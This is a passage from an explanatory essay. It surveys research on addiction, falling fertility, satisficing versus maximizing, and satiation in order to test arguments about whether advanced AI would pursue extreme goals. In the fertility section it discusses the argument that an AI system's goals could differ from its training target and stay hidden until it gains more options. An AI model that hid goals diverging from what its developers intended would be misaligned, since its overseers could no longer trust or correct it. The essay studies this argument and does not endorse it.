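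Heath's patients did not always press most for the current that felt best. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explained this kind of gap by separating "wanting", how strongly a reward or its signals drive behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of having the reward. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can use their faces to measure liking. When Berridge and Robinson altered dopamine, they changed how hard rats worked for a reward but not the faces the rats made, whereas altering the brain's own opioids did change the faces.

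A drug can therefore make a person want it more while she enjoys it no more than before, or even less. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes laboratory studies in which addicted people responded strongly to drug options that they rated as having little value. Such a craving is still a learned value in the broad sense of a lasting influence on choice, but it often isn't one of the person's values on reflection, the ones she would endorse after careful thought. Addiction is therefore an awkward model for an agent that pursues an extreme because it wholeheartedly approves of it.

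### How many users lose control, and for how long

James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994) used a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to calculate what share of people who had ever used each drug had become dependent on it. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later survey to estimate the lifetime chance of becoming dependent and how long it took half of the dependent people to recover.

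| Drug | Dependent so far (Anthony and colleagues) | Lifetime chance of dependence (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Years until half had recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% | 26 |
| Heroin | 23% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% | 5 |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% | 14 |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% | 6 |

The two figures for tobacco differ so much partly because the later survey counted only people who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For every other drug in the table, most users never became dependent. Tobacco is the exception even though nicotine gives little euphoria and laboratory animals make little effort to get it, so the strength of a drug's immediate reward poorly predicts how many users become dependent. Tobacco is also legal, cheap and easy to combine with a job and a family, so smoking conflicts less with smokers' other values.

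Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of people dependent on tobacco, and more than 90% of those dependent on alcohol, cannabis or cocaine, would recover at some point in their lives. These figures are probably too high, because they come from a household survey, which misses people who have died or are in prison. Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues (2001) followed 581 men whom California had committed to a treatment programme for heroin addiction in the early 1960s. After 33 years, nearly half were dead, and many of the survivors were still using heroin.

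American soldiers in Vietnam fared very differently with the same drug. Lee Robins, who led a study of returning soldiers for the US government, reviewed it in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993). About one enlisted man in five became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam. Of those, only 5% became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and 12% within three years, although nearly half tried the drug again.

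The soldiers' surroundings had changed in several ways at once. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap and so pure that men could smoke it, while at home it was expensive, weak and usually injected. The men also returned to families, jobs and friends who did not use it. Many would probably never have tried heroin in peacetime, so they were not typical addicts. The study is strong evidence that people can be addicted to a drug in one setting and recover in another. It does not show how much of the recovery came from the men's own values and how much from the price of heroin.

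### When there is something else to choose

Animal experiments can separate these influences better. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to cocaine or heroin for 30 days. Of the rats given cocaine, 90% died, compared with 36% of those given heroin. The rats lived alone in cages with food and water, but had almost nothing to do except take the drug.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues (2007) made rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. Almost all of the rats (94%) preferred the sweet water. Neither a higher dose of cocaine nor a history of escalating use reversed the preference. Under Redish's original model, rats with enough experience of cocaine should eventually have preferred it to any fixed reward. The preference for sweet water was weaker against heroin, and Ahmed's group later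 found that rats chose heroin over sweet water more often after long daily access to the drug.

How much rats seem to value cocaine also depends on the test. In another common one, the first dose takes one lever press, the second two, the third four, and so on, and rats will usually press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. Redish suggests that repeated pressing relies on habit while choosing between two levers requires comparison, and that the brain systems behind each can assign the same drug different values. A minority of rats choose cocaine even when they could have something sweet. These rats will also cross an electrified floor to reach it, and their share of the group is roughly the share of human users who become addicted.

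Company competes with drugs at least as well as sugar does. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug, either heroin or methamphetamine, and a minute with another rat. The rats nearly always chose the other rat, even if they had scored high on a test of addiction. They came to prefer the drug when the researchers delayed the meeting or punished it with a shock. So valuing company protected the rats only when they could have it promptly and without punishment.

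The protection isn't permanent either. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction against Reacquisition/Reexpression*, mice had learned to prefer a chamber where they got cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different chamber removed the preference and kept it from returning after a little more cocaine. Four more cocaine sessions brought the preference back.

### Extreme pursuit or narrowed choice?

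The psychologist Gene Heyman argued that addiction is a disorder of choice. Lewis (2011), in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*, contrasts this with the view that addiction is a disease. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, take a middle position, arguing that people have little control over their dopamine systems but may still be able to control how those systems affect what they do. This position fits the evidence better than pure compulsion or ordinary choice. Electrodes and drugs can create a very strong pull, but prices, sweet water, company and a change of country all affect whether that pull controls behavior.

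Part of the narrowing concerns time. People and animals value a delayed reward at roughly A/(1 + kd), where A is its full value, d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose a drink is worth 50 and a clear head the next day is worth 100, with k at 2 per day. Ten days before the drink, it is worth 50/21, or 2.4, and the clear head 100/23, or 4.3, so the drinker sincerely plans to stay sober. On the night itself, the drink is worth 50 and the clear head only 33. Addicted people tend to have an unusually high k. The drinker still has his other values and uses them to plan next week, but the drink outweighs them when he has to act.

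An addict who searched for plans as widely as the enchanted broom's program might train as an anaesthetist to get access to opioids, or save for years to buy a lifetime's supply. Addicts do plan, and Redish notes that someone who robs a shop for drug money is not acting out of habit. But their plans seldom extend far beyond the next few doses. Severe addiction can end in an extreme outcome for the person, and sometimes for a family, but usually because fewer things affect each decision. It provides much less evidence about a strong want combined with patient, long-range planning, which the arguments about advanced AI assume.

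Switzerland has partly tested whether addicts would go further if they had the means. Since 1994 it has prescribed heroin to people for whom other treatments had failed, and Gschwend, Rehm and colleagues (2004) found that their doses levelled off. The clinics supervised every injection and capped the amount, so they still imposed external limits. But patients with a secure supply spent less time looking for heroin, and many found work or a stable home. Rats that can press a lever to inject themselves with cocaine also seem to aim for a certain level of the drug, and they press less often when each dose is larger.

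## Why do richer societies have fewer children?

Obesity and addiction usually involve some loss of control, but most couples who stop at one child do so on purpose. People in rich countries could feed and house more children than almost any of their ancestors could, yet they have fewer. By the standard of natural selection this looks like a huge failure, so it has become a common example in arguments about whether AI systems will keep to the purpose of their training.

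### The newest figures

Demographers measure fertility with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if she had them at the rates now typical of each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration, or nearer 2.2 where more children die young. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The true rate may already be lower. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued that humanity has probably fallen below replacement for the first time, pointing to 37 countries where births were recently 9.3% below the UN's projections (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

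East Asia has the lowest fertility rates. Taiwan's fell from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025, its sharpest drop on record, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Singapore's fell to 0.87. South Korea's has begun to recover. It rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.8 in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan, and reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) links the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes towards having children. Even so, if a country's rate stayed at 0.8, each generation would be about 38% as large as the one before, and the great-grandchildren's generation would be less than 6% as large as the first.

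Countries have far lower fertility than when they were poor, but income now only weakly predicts which countries have the lowest. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that fertility has recently fallen mostly in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. Thompson points out in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that fertility is higher in Europe than in Thailand, and higher in Tokyo than in Mexico City.

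### Success without descendants

In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining called low fertility among successful people the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. The field assumed that individuals use favourable surroundings to increase their genetic share of the next generation. But in modern cities, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. Vining found the opposite pattern only in people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and noted that sociobiologists cited this group most often.

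Contraception makes a small family easier to achieve, but it doesn't explain why people want one. Selection gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for babies once they arrive, which was enough as long as sex led to pregnancy. But French families began to shrink in the late eighteenth century, and American women went from about seven children each in 1800 to little more than two by 1940, two decades before the pill. Couples managed this with abstinence, withdrawal, condoms and abortion. The economist Lant Pritchett (1994) compared countries and found that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility. People may adjust their stated wishes to the families they have, but the decline before the pill also suggests that couples had fewer children because they wanted fewer.

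The economist Gary Becker proposed that parents trade off how many children they have against how much they spend on each. A third child might cost 5% of a family's income, but 20% if the parents come to expect tutoring and university for each child. Higher wages also raise the cost of a child, because a parent who stays at home gives up more pay.

Small families don't seem to maximize fitness, at least over the generations anyone has been able to follow. They could do so if parents spent more on each child and these well-equipped children went on to leave more descendants. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested this with about 14,000 Swedes born in the early twentieth century and all their descendants. The descendants of small families did better at school and earned more, but there were fewer of them, and the gap did not close in later generations.

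Status competition could lead parents to spend more per child than they otherwise would. Seongeun Kim, Michèle Tertilt and Minchul Yum (2024) built an economic model of South Korea in which parents care how their children's education compares with that of other children. They estimated that, under the model's assumptions, fertility would be 28% higher without this concern. An increase of that size would have raised the 2023 rate from 0.72 to about 0.92 children per woman, still less than half the replacement rate.

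People also copy the families they see. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the spread of the Brazilian television network Globo, whose soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none. The signal reached different areas in different years, and births fell by about 5% after it arrived. That timing is hard to explain by income or contraception alone. Israel is also evidence for the role of culture, because its women have close to three children each even though the country is rich, well educated and well supplied with contraceptives.

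Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that none of the usual mechanisms fits the worldwide pattern. Their own conjecture, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), is that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They add that because children come in whole numbers, small changes in circumstances can have large effects. If 100 women have 180 children and half of them then decide to have one fewer, the average drops from 1.8 to 1.3. The next generation is more than a quarter smaller, even though no one in the example has taken up an extreme way of life.

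### What a lottery can show

Vining's pattern has partly reversed in Sweden. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used tax records to add up the incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every cohort, and among women the link changed from negative to positive. The richest men more often had two, three or four children, but not huge families, while men with very low incomes increasingly had none (Kolk, quoted in Gaskell, *Income And Fertility In Sweden Buck International Trends*). In some other rich countries, including the United States, the best-educated women still typically have the fewest children, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A changing relationship*.

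Tax records cannot show that income *causes* births. A dependable man may find it easier both to keep a job and to find a wife, and a man may work longer hours because he has become a father. Kolk's measure of income also includes child support and parental benefits, according to Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children* (2022), so having children raises it directly.

A lottery avoids these problems because chance decides who gets the money. People who buy many tickets may still differ from people who buy few, so *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) compares only players who had the same chances. In one Swedish lottery, it matches each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same sex and similar age who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. In another, it compares people who had all won a turn on a television show, where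 each drew a prize of random size. Within such a group, character, health and the wish for a family can't influence the prize. If those who won more later have more children, either the money caused the difference or it arose by chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance alone would produce such a difference.

The study covered nearly 77,000 people aged 18 to 44, and government registers recorded their marriages and children for up to ten years. Each million kronor won (about $140,000, more than five years' disposable income for a typical Swede) raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or about 30%. Over ten years it gave men an average of 0.056 extra children, a rise of 14%. An estimated 20% to 40% of the extra births came through marriage. Women's marriages and births also rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from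 no effect. The difference between the sexes could also be chance.

For men and women together, winning a million kronor led to 0.033 more children over ten years, or one extra child for every 30 wins of that size. Lottery studies elsewhere found effects of a similar order. When Cesarini and colleagues combined their results with studies from Taiwan and the United States, $100,000 produced about 0.01 extra children per winner over five years, and the American study alone found no lasting increase. The effect was larger in Georgia's 1832 land lottery. Winners received plots worth about five years of an unskilled worker's pay and went on to have 0.18 more children than losers.

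Money by itself therefore seems to raise births a little, so something else that comes with economic growth must explain why richer societies have fewer children. Candidates include longer schooling, changed customs and higher wages, which, unlike a lottery prize, increase the pay a parent gives up by staying at home. But a lottery winner also moves up relative to his neighbours, and if women choose husbands partly by relative position, making everyone richer would not produce more marriages.

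Swedish lottery winners barely changed their family size. If their main aim had been to have descendants, they would have put much of their winnings into raising more children.

### The argument from inclusive genetic fitness

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument about AI on facts like these. Natural selection could not give human ancestors an understanding of genes, so it gave them drives such as lust, affection and the pursuit of rank. When people had few options, acting on those drives was much the same as pursuing inclusive genetic fitness. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they did so to get what they wanted, even when it no longer produced offspring. Contraception is the clearest example, because its inventors understood reproduction and used that knowledge to prevent it.

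A difference between an AI system's goals and the standard its developers trained it on might likewise stay hidden until the system has more options. Greater intelligence would not remove the difference, since the biologists who understand fitness best do not have unusually large families.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, replies that humans are a great success by evolution's standard. There are more than eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated that humans weigh roughly ten times as much as all wild mammals combined. Cannell argues that if minds as clever as ours had stopped spreading our genes, the human population should have shrunk, but it grew.

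Cannell is right about the record so far, and anyone who describes human evolution as a total failure of control has to explain it. But population numbers are weaker evidence about what people want. Population grew largely because food became plentiful and fewer children died, and parents care about their children's survival without thinking about gene counts. Natural selection also favours genes that spread faster than rival genes in the same population, whether or not the species becomes more numerous. And the growth may end soon. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that world population will peak at about nine billion around 2056 and then fall.

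Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues instead that people still want much of what evolution favoured. They want to stay alive, eat well, have sex and be respected, and most want children. In Gallup's 2023 survey, Americans' ideal number of children averaged 2.7, well above the number they actually have. On this view, the match between what people want and what evolution favoured is imperfect but substantial, and an AI system whose values matched human interests as closely might not be a disaster.

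Soares argued against that hope in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). People regularly trade fitness away for other things, and he argued that if an AI system's goals included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. How reassuring Grace's point is depends on the standard we apply. A country that stays at 0.8 children per woman is doing very badly by the standard of fitness, even if its people lead full lives by their own standards.

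A third group of researchers doubts that the present gap will last. Oskar Burger and John DeLong argued in *What if fertility decline is not permanent?* (2016) that selection continues in modern populations and should favour inherited traits that lead people to have more children under modern conditions. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) added inheritance to the UN's method of projecting fertility and found that fertility in low-fertility countries tends to rise, because children from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more children.

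The effect is easy to estimate. Let μ be the average number of children, σ² the variance, and h² the heritability, the share of the variation that comes from genes. People with four children contribute four members to the next generation and people with none contribute nobody, so the average child comes from a larger family than the average adult has. In a simple model, the next generation's average is

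μ′ = μ + h²σ²/μ

If average fertility is 1.8 children, with a variance of 1.5 and a heritability of 0.2 (invented but plausible values), selection raises the average by 0.17, to 1.97, in one generation, provided nothing else changes. Taiwan's rate fell by 0.19 in a single year. Vining had already noted that most shifts in human traits come from changed surroundings, not genes, and surroundings could easily keep changing fertility faster than selection does. Custom can also act faster than genes, as it does among the Amish, a religious farming community in North America whose numbers double about every 20 years. Selection may eventually produce people who want larger families in a world with contraceptives, but it would do so by replacing couples who prefer small families with other people's descendants, not by changing those couples' minds.

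### Parting from fitness without going to extremes

Low fertility shows that people's values can differ from what evolution selected for, but not that those values then become extreme. A better test is whether people pursue sex, children and status without limit once they have the means.

Contraception made sex much less likely to lead to pregnancy, but people did not respond by having as much sex as possible. Jean Twenge, Ryne Sherman and Brooke Wells (2017) found that American adults had sex about nine fewer times a year in the early 2010s than in the late 1990s. Work, tiredness, screens and the lack of a partner all limit how often people have sex, and most couples satisfy their desire long before they run out of opportunities.

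Similarly, a man who wanted descendants above everything else could donate to every sperm bank that would accept him, at almost no expense. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch donor, came close to doing so and fathered at least 550 children before a court ordered him to stop in 2023. Elon Musk has at least 14 children, according to AEI, an American research institute. Few other men with the same opportunities do anything similar, which is why these two are famous for it.

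Some rulers in the past had far more children. A French visitor, Dominique Busnot, credited Sultan Moulay Ismail of Morocco with 1,171 children by 1704, and Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer (2014) calculated that the number was biologically possible. The sultan had hundreds of concubines, who had little freedom to refuse him. So rich men today have fewer children partly because of external limits, especially women's freedom to refuse and laws against polygamy. But these limits can't explain why a billionaire whose wife is willing to have more children usually stops at two or three.

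Status is the hardest of the three to satisfy, because it depends on being ahead of others. South Korean families spent 29.2 trillion won, roughly $20 billion, on private tuition in 2024, and about 80% of schoolchildren received some. If every family buys more lessons, the children's ranking stays the same and each family still has a reason to buy more. Most of these parents only want to keep their own child from falling behind, but spending escalates because families react to one another.

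## Do people search for the best option or stop at good enough?

Most people who could have more sex, children or status stop well short of the most they could get. One possible reason is that people rarely look for a maximum. The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that they look for something good enough and then stop. This habit might survive when a person gains more power. But people might stop only because it is tiring and expensive to keep looking, in which case the habit would fade as looking became easier.

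### Simon's house seller

Economists of the time assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and choose the highest. Simon saw no evidence that anyone makes these calculations in a choice of any complexity. In his simplest model, a person sorts outcomes into two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. Offers arrive one at a time, and she takes the first that meets her price. She would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but she may never have both offers at once. Her price is her aspiration level, the standard she currently treats as good enough. Simon expected it to rise when good offers come easily and fall when they don't.

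Stopping at good enough saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 ways to play the next 16 moves, eight by each player, from the middle of a chess game. When he looked only for a clearly good line of play in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences of moves.

Many choices involve several values that have no common unit. Simon's example is a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. His rule is to set a standard for each value and accept an option that meets all of them. Suppose someone scores jobs on pay, free time and colleagues, and wants at least 4 on each. One job scores 30, 1 and 5, and another scores 6, 6 and 6. A person who adds up the scores takes the first job, by 36 points to 18. A person who follows Simon's rule turns it down because it would leave her almost no free time. She would do so even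 if it were the first job she saw, so this kind of moderation doesn't depend on how much effort searching takes. But the rule protects only the values for which she has set a standard, so a satisficing agent could still do serious damage to others.

Simon gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could calculate. They disliked the gamble and tried to invent safer options that the problem did not allow. He offered this only as a casual observation.

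Simon used the word "satisfice" in a second paper, in 1956, on how simple a creature's mind could be. He imagined an animal that wanders looking for food and has to eat before its reserves run out. It can survive without comparing every route, and it can meet several needs without weighing them on a single scale. He concluded that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not, in general, optimize.

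### People who say they want the best

Simon thought that everyone satisfices. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) proposed that some people satisfice while others look for the best option, and they wrote a questionnaire, the Maximization Scale, to measure this difference. People rate their agreement with 13 statements on a scale of 1 to 7. One statement is "I never settle for second best," and others describe checking other radio stations while fairly happy with the current one, or struggling to pick the best video to rent.

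The researchers gave the questionnaire to 1,747 people, including students, health workers and passengers at a railway station. The average score was 3.88, close to the middle of the scale. People with higher scores reported more regret (a correlation of 0.52), more depression (0.34) and less happiness (−0.25). The scale therefore accounts for only about 6% of the differences in happiness. The survey also can't show whether searching for the best option makes people unhappy or whether unhappy people are more likely to search for it.

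Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), tested whether people who search for the best option, called maximizers, get better outcomes. They recruited 548 students at 11 American colleges and universities and surveyed them three times during their final year, as they looked for jobs. Students in the top half on maximizing found jobs with an average salary of $44,515, 20% more than the bottom half's $37,085. But they were less satisfied with those jobs, scoring 7.02 out of 9 compared with 7.58 for the bottom half.

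The researchers controlled for grades, subject and university rank, but ambition or family connections could still explain part of the salary gap. Many students had also dropped out of the study or not yet accepted a job by the last survey, so the salary comparison covers only a small part of the original group. The high scorers did not get significantly more interviews or offers, but they relied more on rankings, family, classmates and careers advisers, which seems to account for some of their higher pay.

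These "maximizers" did not search very far. Outside the 15 top-ranked universities, the typical high scorer planned to apply for 20 jobs and the typical low scorer for 10. At the top 15, both typically planned to apply for 30. Twenty applications cover a tiny fraction of the jobs open to an American graduate, and someone choosing among them can still care about the work, the city and the people as well as the pay. The enchanted broom's program, by contrast, compares every plan it can find by a single score. High scorers are somewhat pickier people comparing a small number of ordinary options, so their unhappiness and higher pay are very little evidence of what real maximizing would do to someone's life.

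### What the questionnaire measures

The scale mixes high standards, wide searching and difficulty deciding, which need not go together. Other researchers analysed answers from more than 5,000 people and found that high standards were unrelated to happiness or depression. People who searched widely or had difficulty deciding tended to have more regret and less satisfaction with life, and those who had difficulty deciding also tended to be more depressed.

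Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy*, objected that many statements on the earlier scale have little to do with wanting the best option. For example, a person who writes several drafts of a simple letter may just be anxious. The three researchers wrote a new scale that mostly measures high standards, and scores on it were unrelated to life satisfaction. Another group dropped high standards from its definition of maximizing, so two studies of "maximizing" can measure quite different things. By 2016 researchers had published 11 competing scales.

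Researchers still use the original scale, although answers within each of its three parts agree only loosely. *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19*, a 2024 study of coping during the pandemic, reports reliabilities of 0.57 to 0.59 for the parts. A perfect reliability would be 1, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

Maximizers nevertheless tend to have lower wellbeing, according to *The wellbeing implications of maximizing* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2022), which combined 683 results from 108 papers and more than 47,000 people. The gap was smaller when people concentrated on the process of choosing instead of the outcome. *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More* (2025) replaced the questionnaire with a year of records from Taobao, China's largest shopping site. Shoppers who compared many alternatives abandoned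 more purchases and had more regrets about those they made, yet they searched widely again the next time.

### A preference or a response to cost?

Regret and tiredness count against searching, just as lost time and money do. A person who stops at good enough may not want anything better, or she may want the best but find that looking for it isn't worth the trouble. A standard problem from the mathematics of optimal stopping distinguishes these two cases.

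Offers arrive one at a time, each worth some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Seeing an offer costs c. If the searcher already has an offer worth z, the next one will beat it with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it will be better by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more look is therefore (1 − z)²/2. She should keep going as long as this exceeds c, and stop at the value of z where the two are equal:

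z = 1 − √(2c)

This rule holds for costs up to 0.5. Thomas Ferguson derives it in *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of his textbook on optimal stopping, and shows that it stays the same whether or not the searcher can go back to earlier offers.

| Cost per offer (c) | Lowest acceptable offer (z) | Average number of offers seen | Average value accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 |
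| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 |

A person who accepts 0.80 when each offer costs 0.02 may be content with 0.80, or she may have calculated that searching further isn't worth the cost. Lowering the cost to 0.0002 would show which. A contented person would still accept any offer of at least 0.80, which takes five offers on average to find, while a calculating person would reject everything below 0.98. If most people are calculating, their willingness to settle would largely disappear in a mind that could compare options with almost no effort.

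Simon doubted that people know their search costs, so he did not think they could follow a rule that depends on them. In his example, a house seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as she sees what buyers offer. But like someone following the rule, she would become choosier if good offers came more easily, so Simon's account does not guarantee that a person's standards would stay the same.

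The table also assumes the searcher judges every offer correctly. If her score leaves out something she cares about, extremal Goodhart makes picking the best of 500 riskier than picking the best of five.

People seem to search harder when they think more is at stake. *Maximize when valuable* treats maximizing as varying from one area of life to another, so the same person may be choosy about jobs and careless about soap. *Taking Decisions Too Seriously* suggests that maximizers see more at stake in the same decision than other people do. It tested this by asking 202 Americans to rate the importance of buying 11 products, from a toothbrush to a car. Both ideas fit the view that people roughly weigh the benefit of more searching against the effort.

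### What people do when search is cheap

Online shopping made searching much easier. In the 1980s, Sharon Beatty and Scott Smith reported that people visited about three shops before buying a major appliance. Early research on the web found little change in how much people searched. Eric Johnson and colleagues (2004) counted an average of 1.2 bookselling sites per household, and De los Santos (2018), in *Consumer search on the Internet*, likewise found that book buyers visited few shops and strongly favoured the well-known ones.

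Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2016), in *Returns to Consumer Search*, argued that such counts cover only the last step of a longer search. They used eBay's own records to follow the same people from day to day. Over 30 days, 500,000 users made an average of 144 searches and 4 purchases each, or 36 searches per purchase. About 5% were still searching for the same product after a month. That ratio overstates the searching behind each purchase because it includes searches for things people never bought, but it also leaves out searches on other sites.

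Blake and colleagues also estimated the cost of searching. Buyers saved about 25 cents for each page of results they looked at, so they probably valued the effort of looking at one more page at roughly that much. At a minute per page, this comes to $15 an hour. Earlier studies, which had data on less of people's searching, implied between $81 and $1,800 an hour. More patient users searched more, as we would expect if cost is what stops people.

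So shoppers search a great deal when searching is easy, which favours the view that they settle because searching takes time and effort. But they still see few of the available listings. A search for "watch" on eBay returned more than 1.4 million listings, 50 to a page. Someone who read 36 full pages would have seen 1,800 of them, or about 0.13%. Most users also left the results in eBay's default order, which the company designed to bring in as much revenue as possible, so here too a company does much of the searching for them.

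Shoppers don't closely follow the rule of stopping at the first good-enough option. *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing and Purchasing* (De los Santos, Hortacsu and Wildenbeest, 2012) found that people often return to a shop they had already visited, and that the prices they find don't affect whether they keep looking. The data better fit a model in which people choose a few shops in advance and buy from the best of them. These shoppers may still keep their lists short to save effort, even though they aren't holding out for a set standard.

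Even when options are easy to find, comparing them takes effort. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000), 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) later combined 50 experiments of this type and found an average effect close to zero, so large selections put people off only in some circumstances. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a review of this research, maximizers have more trouble with large selections because they try to compare everything. A machine that could compare thousands of options in a second would not have this difficulty.

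Dating is a better test of whether people can settle, because so much depends on the choice. Alison Lenton and Marco Francesconi (2010) studied 84 speed-dating events and found that at larger ones, people relied more on things they could judge at a glance, such as age and height, and less on education or occupation. With more options, people thus chose based on a narrower set of values, which is a small step towards the single score in the arguments about AI.

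People who search for partners online don't seem to keep searching forever. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated that 39% of the heterosexual American couples who got together in 2017 had met online. In an earlier study, Rosenfeld found that couples who met online were no more likely to break up than other couples, and that the heterosexual ones married sooner. These couples don't include people who never stop looking, so the finding can't rule out that dating sites keep some users single.

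In the stopping rule, a partner is an offer with a fixed value, but people grow attached to the person they live with. After five happy years, a stranger with a more impressive profile is usually not a better offer. Someone who stops looking because of this attachment is acting on a value she has learned, so easier search gives her no reason to start again.

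## Do wants level off as people get more?

A person who has settled for a good-enough job may start looking again once the novelty wears off. Two opposing processes affect whether she does. Satiation weakens a want as it is met, so a thirsty man stops drinking after a few glasses of water. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure people take in what they already have. A pay rise that delighted someone in March may feel like a normal salary by December, and he may then go after the next rise, and the one after that.

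### Wants with a set point

Hunger and thirst level off because the body needs only so much food and water. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a theory of reward. Each variable that the body regulates, such as water or temperature, has an ideal level, its set point. They define an animal's drive as its distance from these set points:

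D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first variable and h₁* is its set point, while n and m determine how steeply drive grows with distance. If a glass of water changes the animal's state from H to H + K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose a man is three glasses short of his set point for water and needs nothing else. With n = 4 and m = 2, his drive is the square of his distance from the set point.

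| Glass | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The fourth glass takes him past the set point, so its reward is negative. If he were also four units short of food, his drive would start at √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or 18.4, and the first glass would lower it to 16.5, a reward of 1.9 instead of 5. An urgent need makes everything else less rewarding until the animal meets it. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain why hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

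An animal that follows this rule is a maximizer. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if it values later rewards less than earlier ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimizes its deviation from the set points, with later deviations counting for less in the same way. The drinker's score, unlike the enchanted broom's, falls after the third glass, so hard optimization doesn't have to produce an extreme.

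The rule can fail when an animal misjudges what it is consuming. The body absorbs food and water slowly, so the animal has to estimate their effect from taste. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water that went straight into the stomach, even though both quenched their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how far it will meet a need.

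### Does the pleasure of having more wear off?

Money and rank have no obvious set point in the body, so adaptation matters more for them. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, as Diener, Lucas and Scollon explain in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*. In their view, people keep striving because they wrongly expect the next success to make them happier for good. According to Replication Index (2026), Brickman's version of the theory implies that the same life can seem good or bad depending on whether the recent past was worse or better.

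Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea in 1978 by interviewing 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the non-winners at 3.82, a difference that chance could easily explain. But with groups this small, a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations would not have been statistically significant. The study was also weak evidence that people get used to misfortune. Diener and colleagues calculated from its data that the paralysed people were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the non-winners, which most psychologists would consider a large gap.

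Longer studies show that people adapt to some events much more than to others. Diener and colleagues report that Germans who married were briefly happier and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their life satisfaction, and people who lost their jobs had lasting declines.

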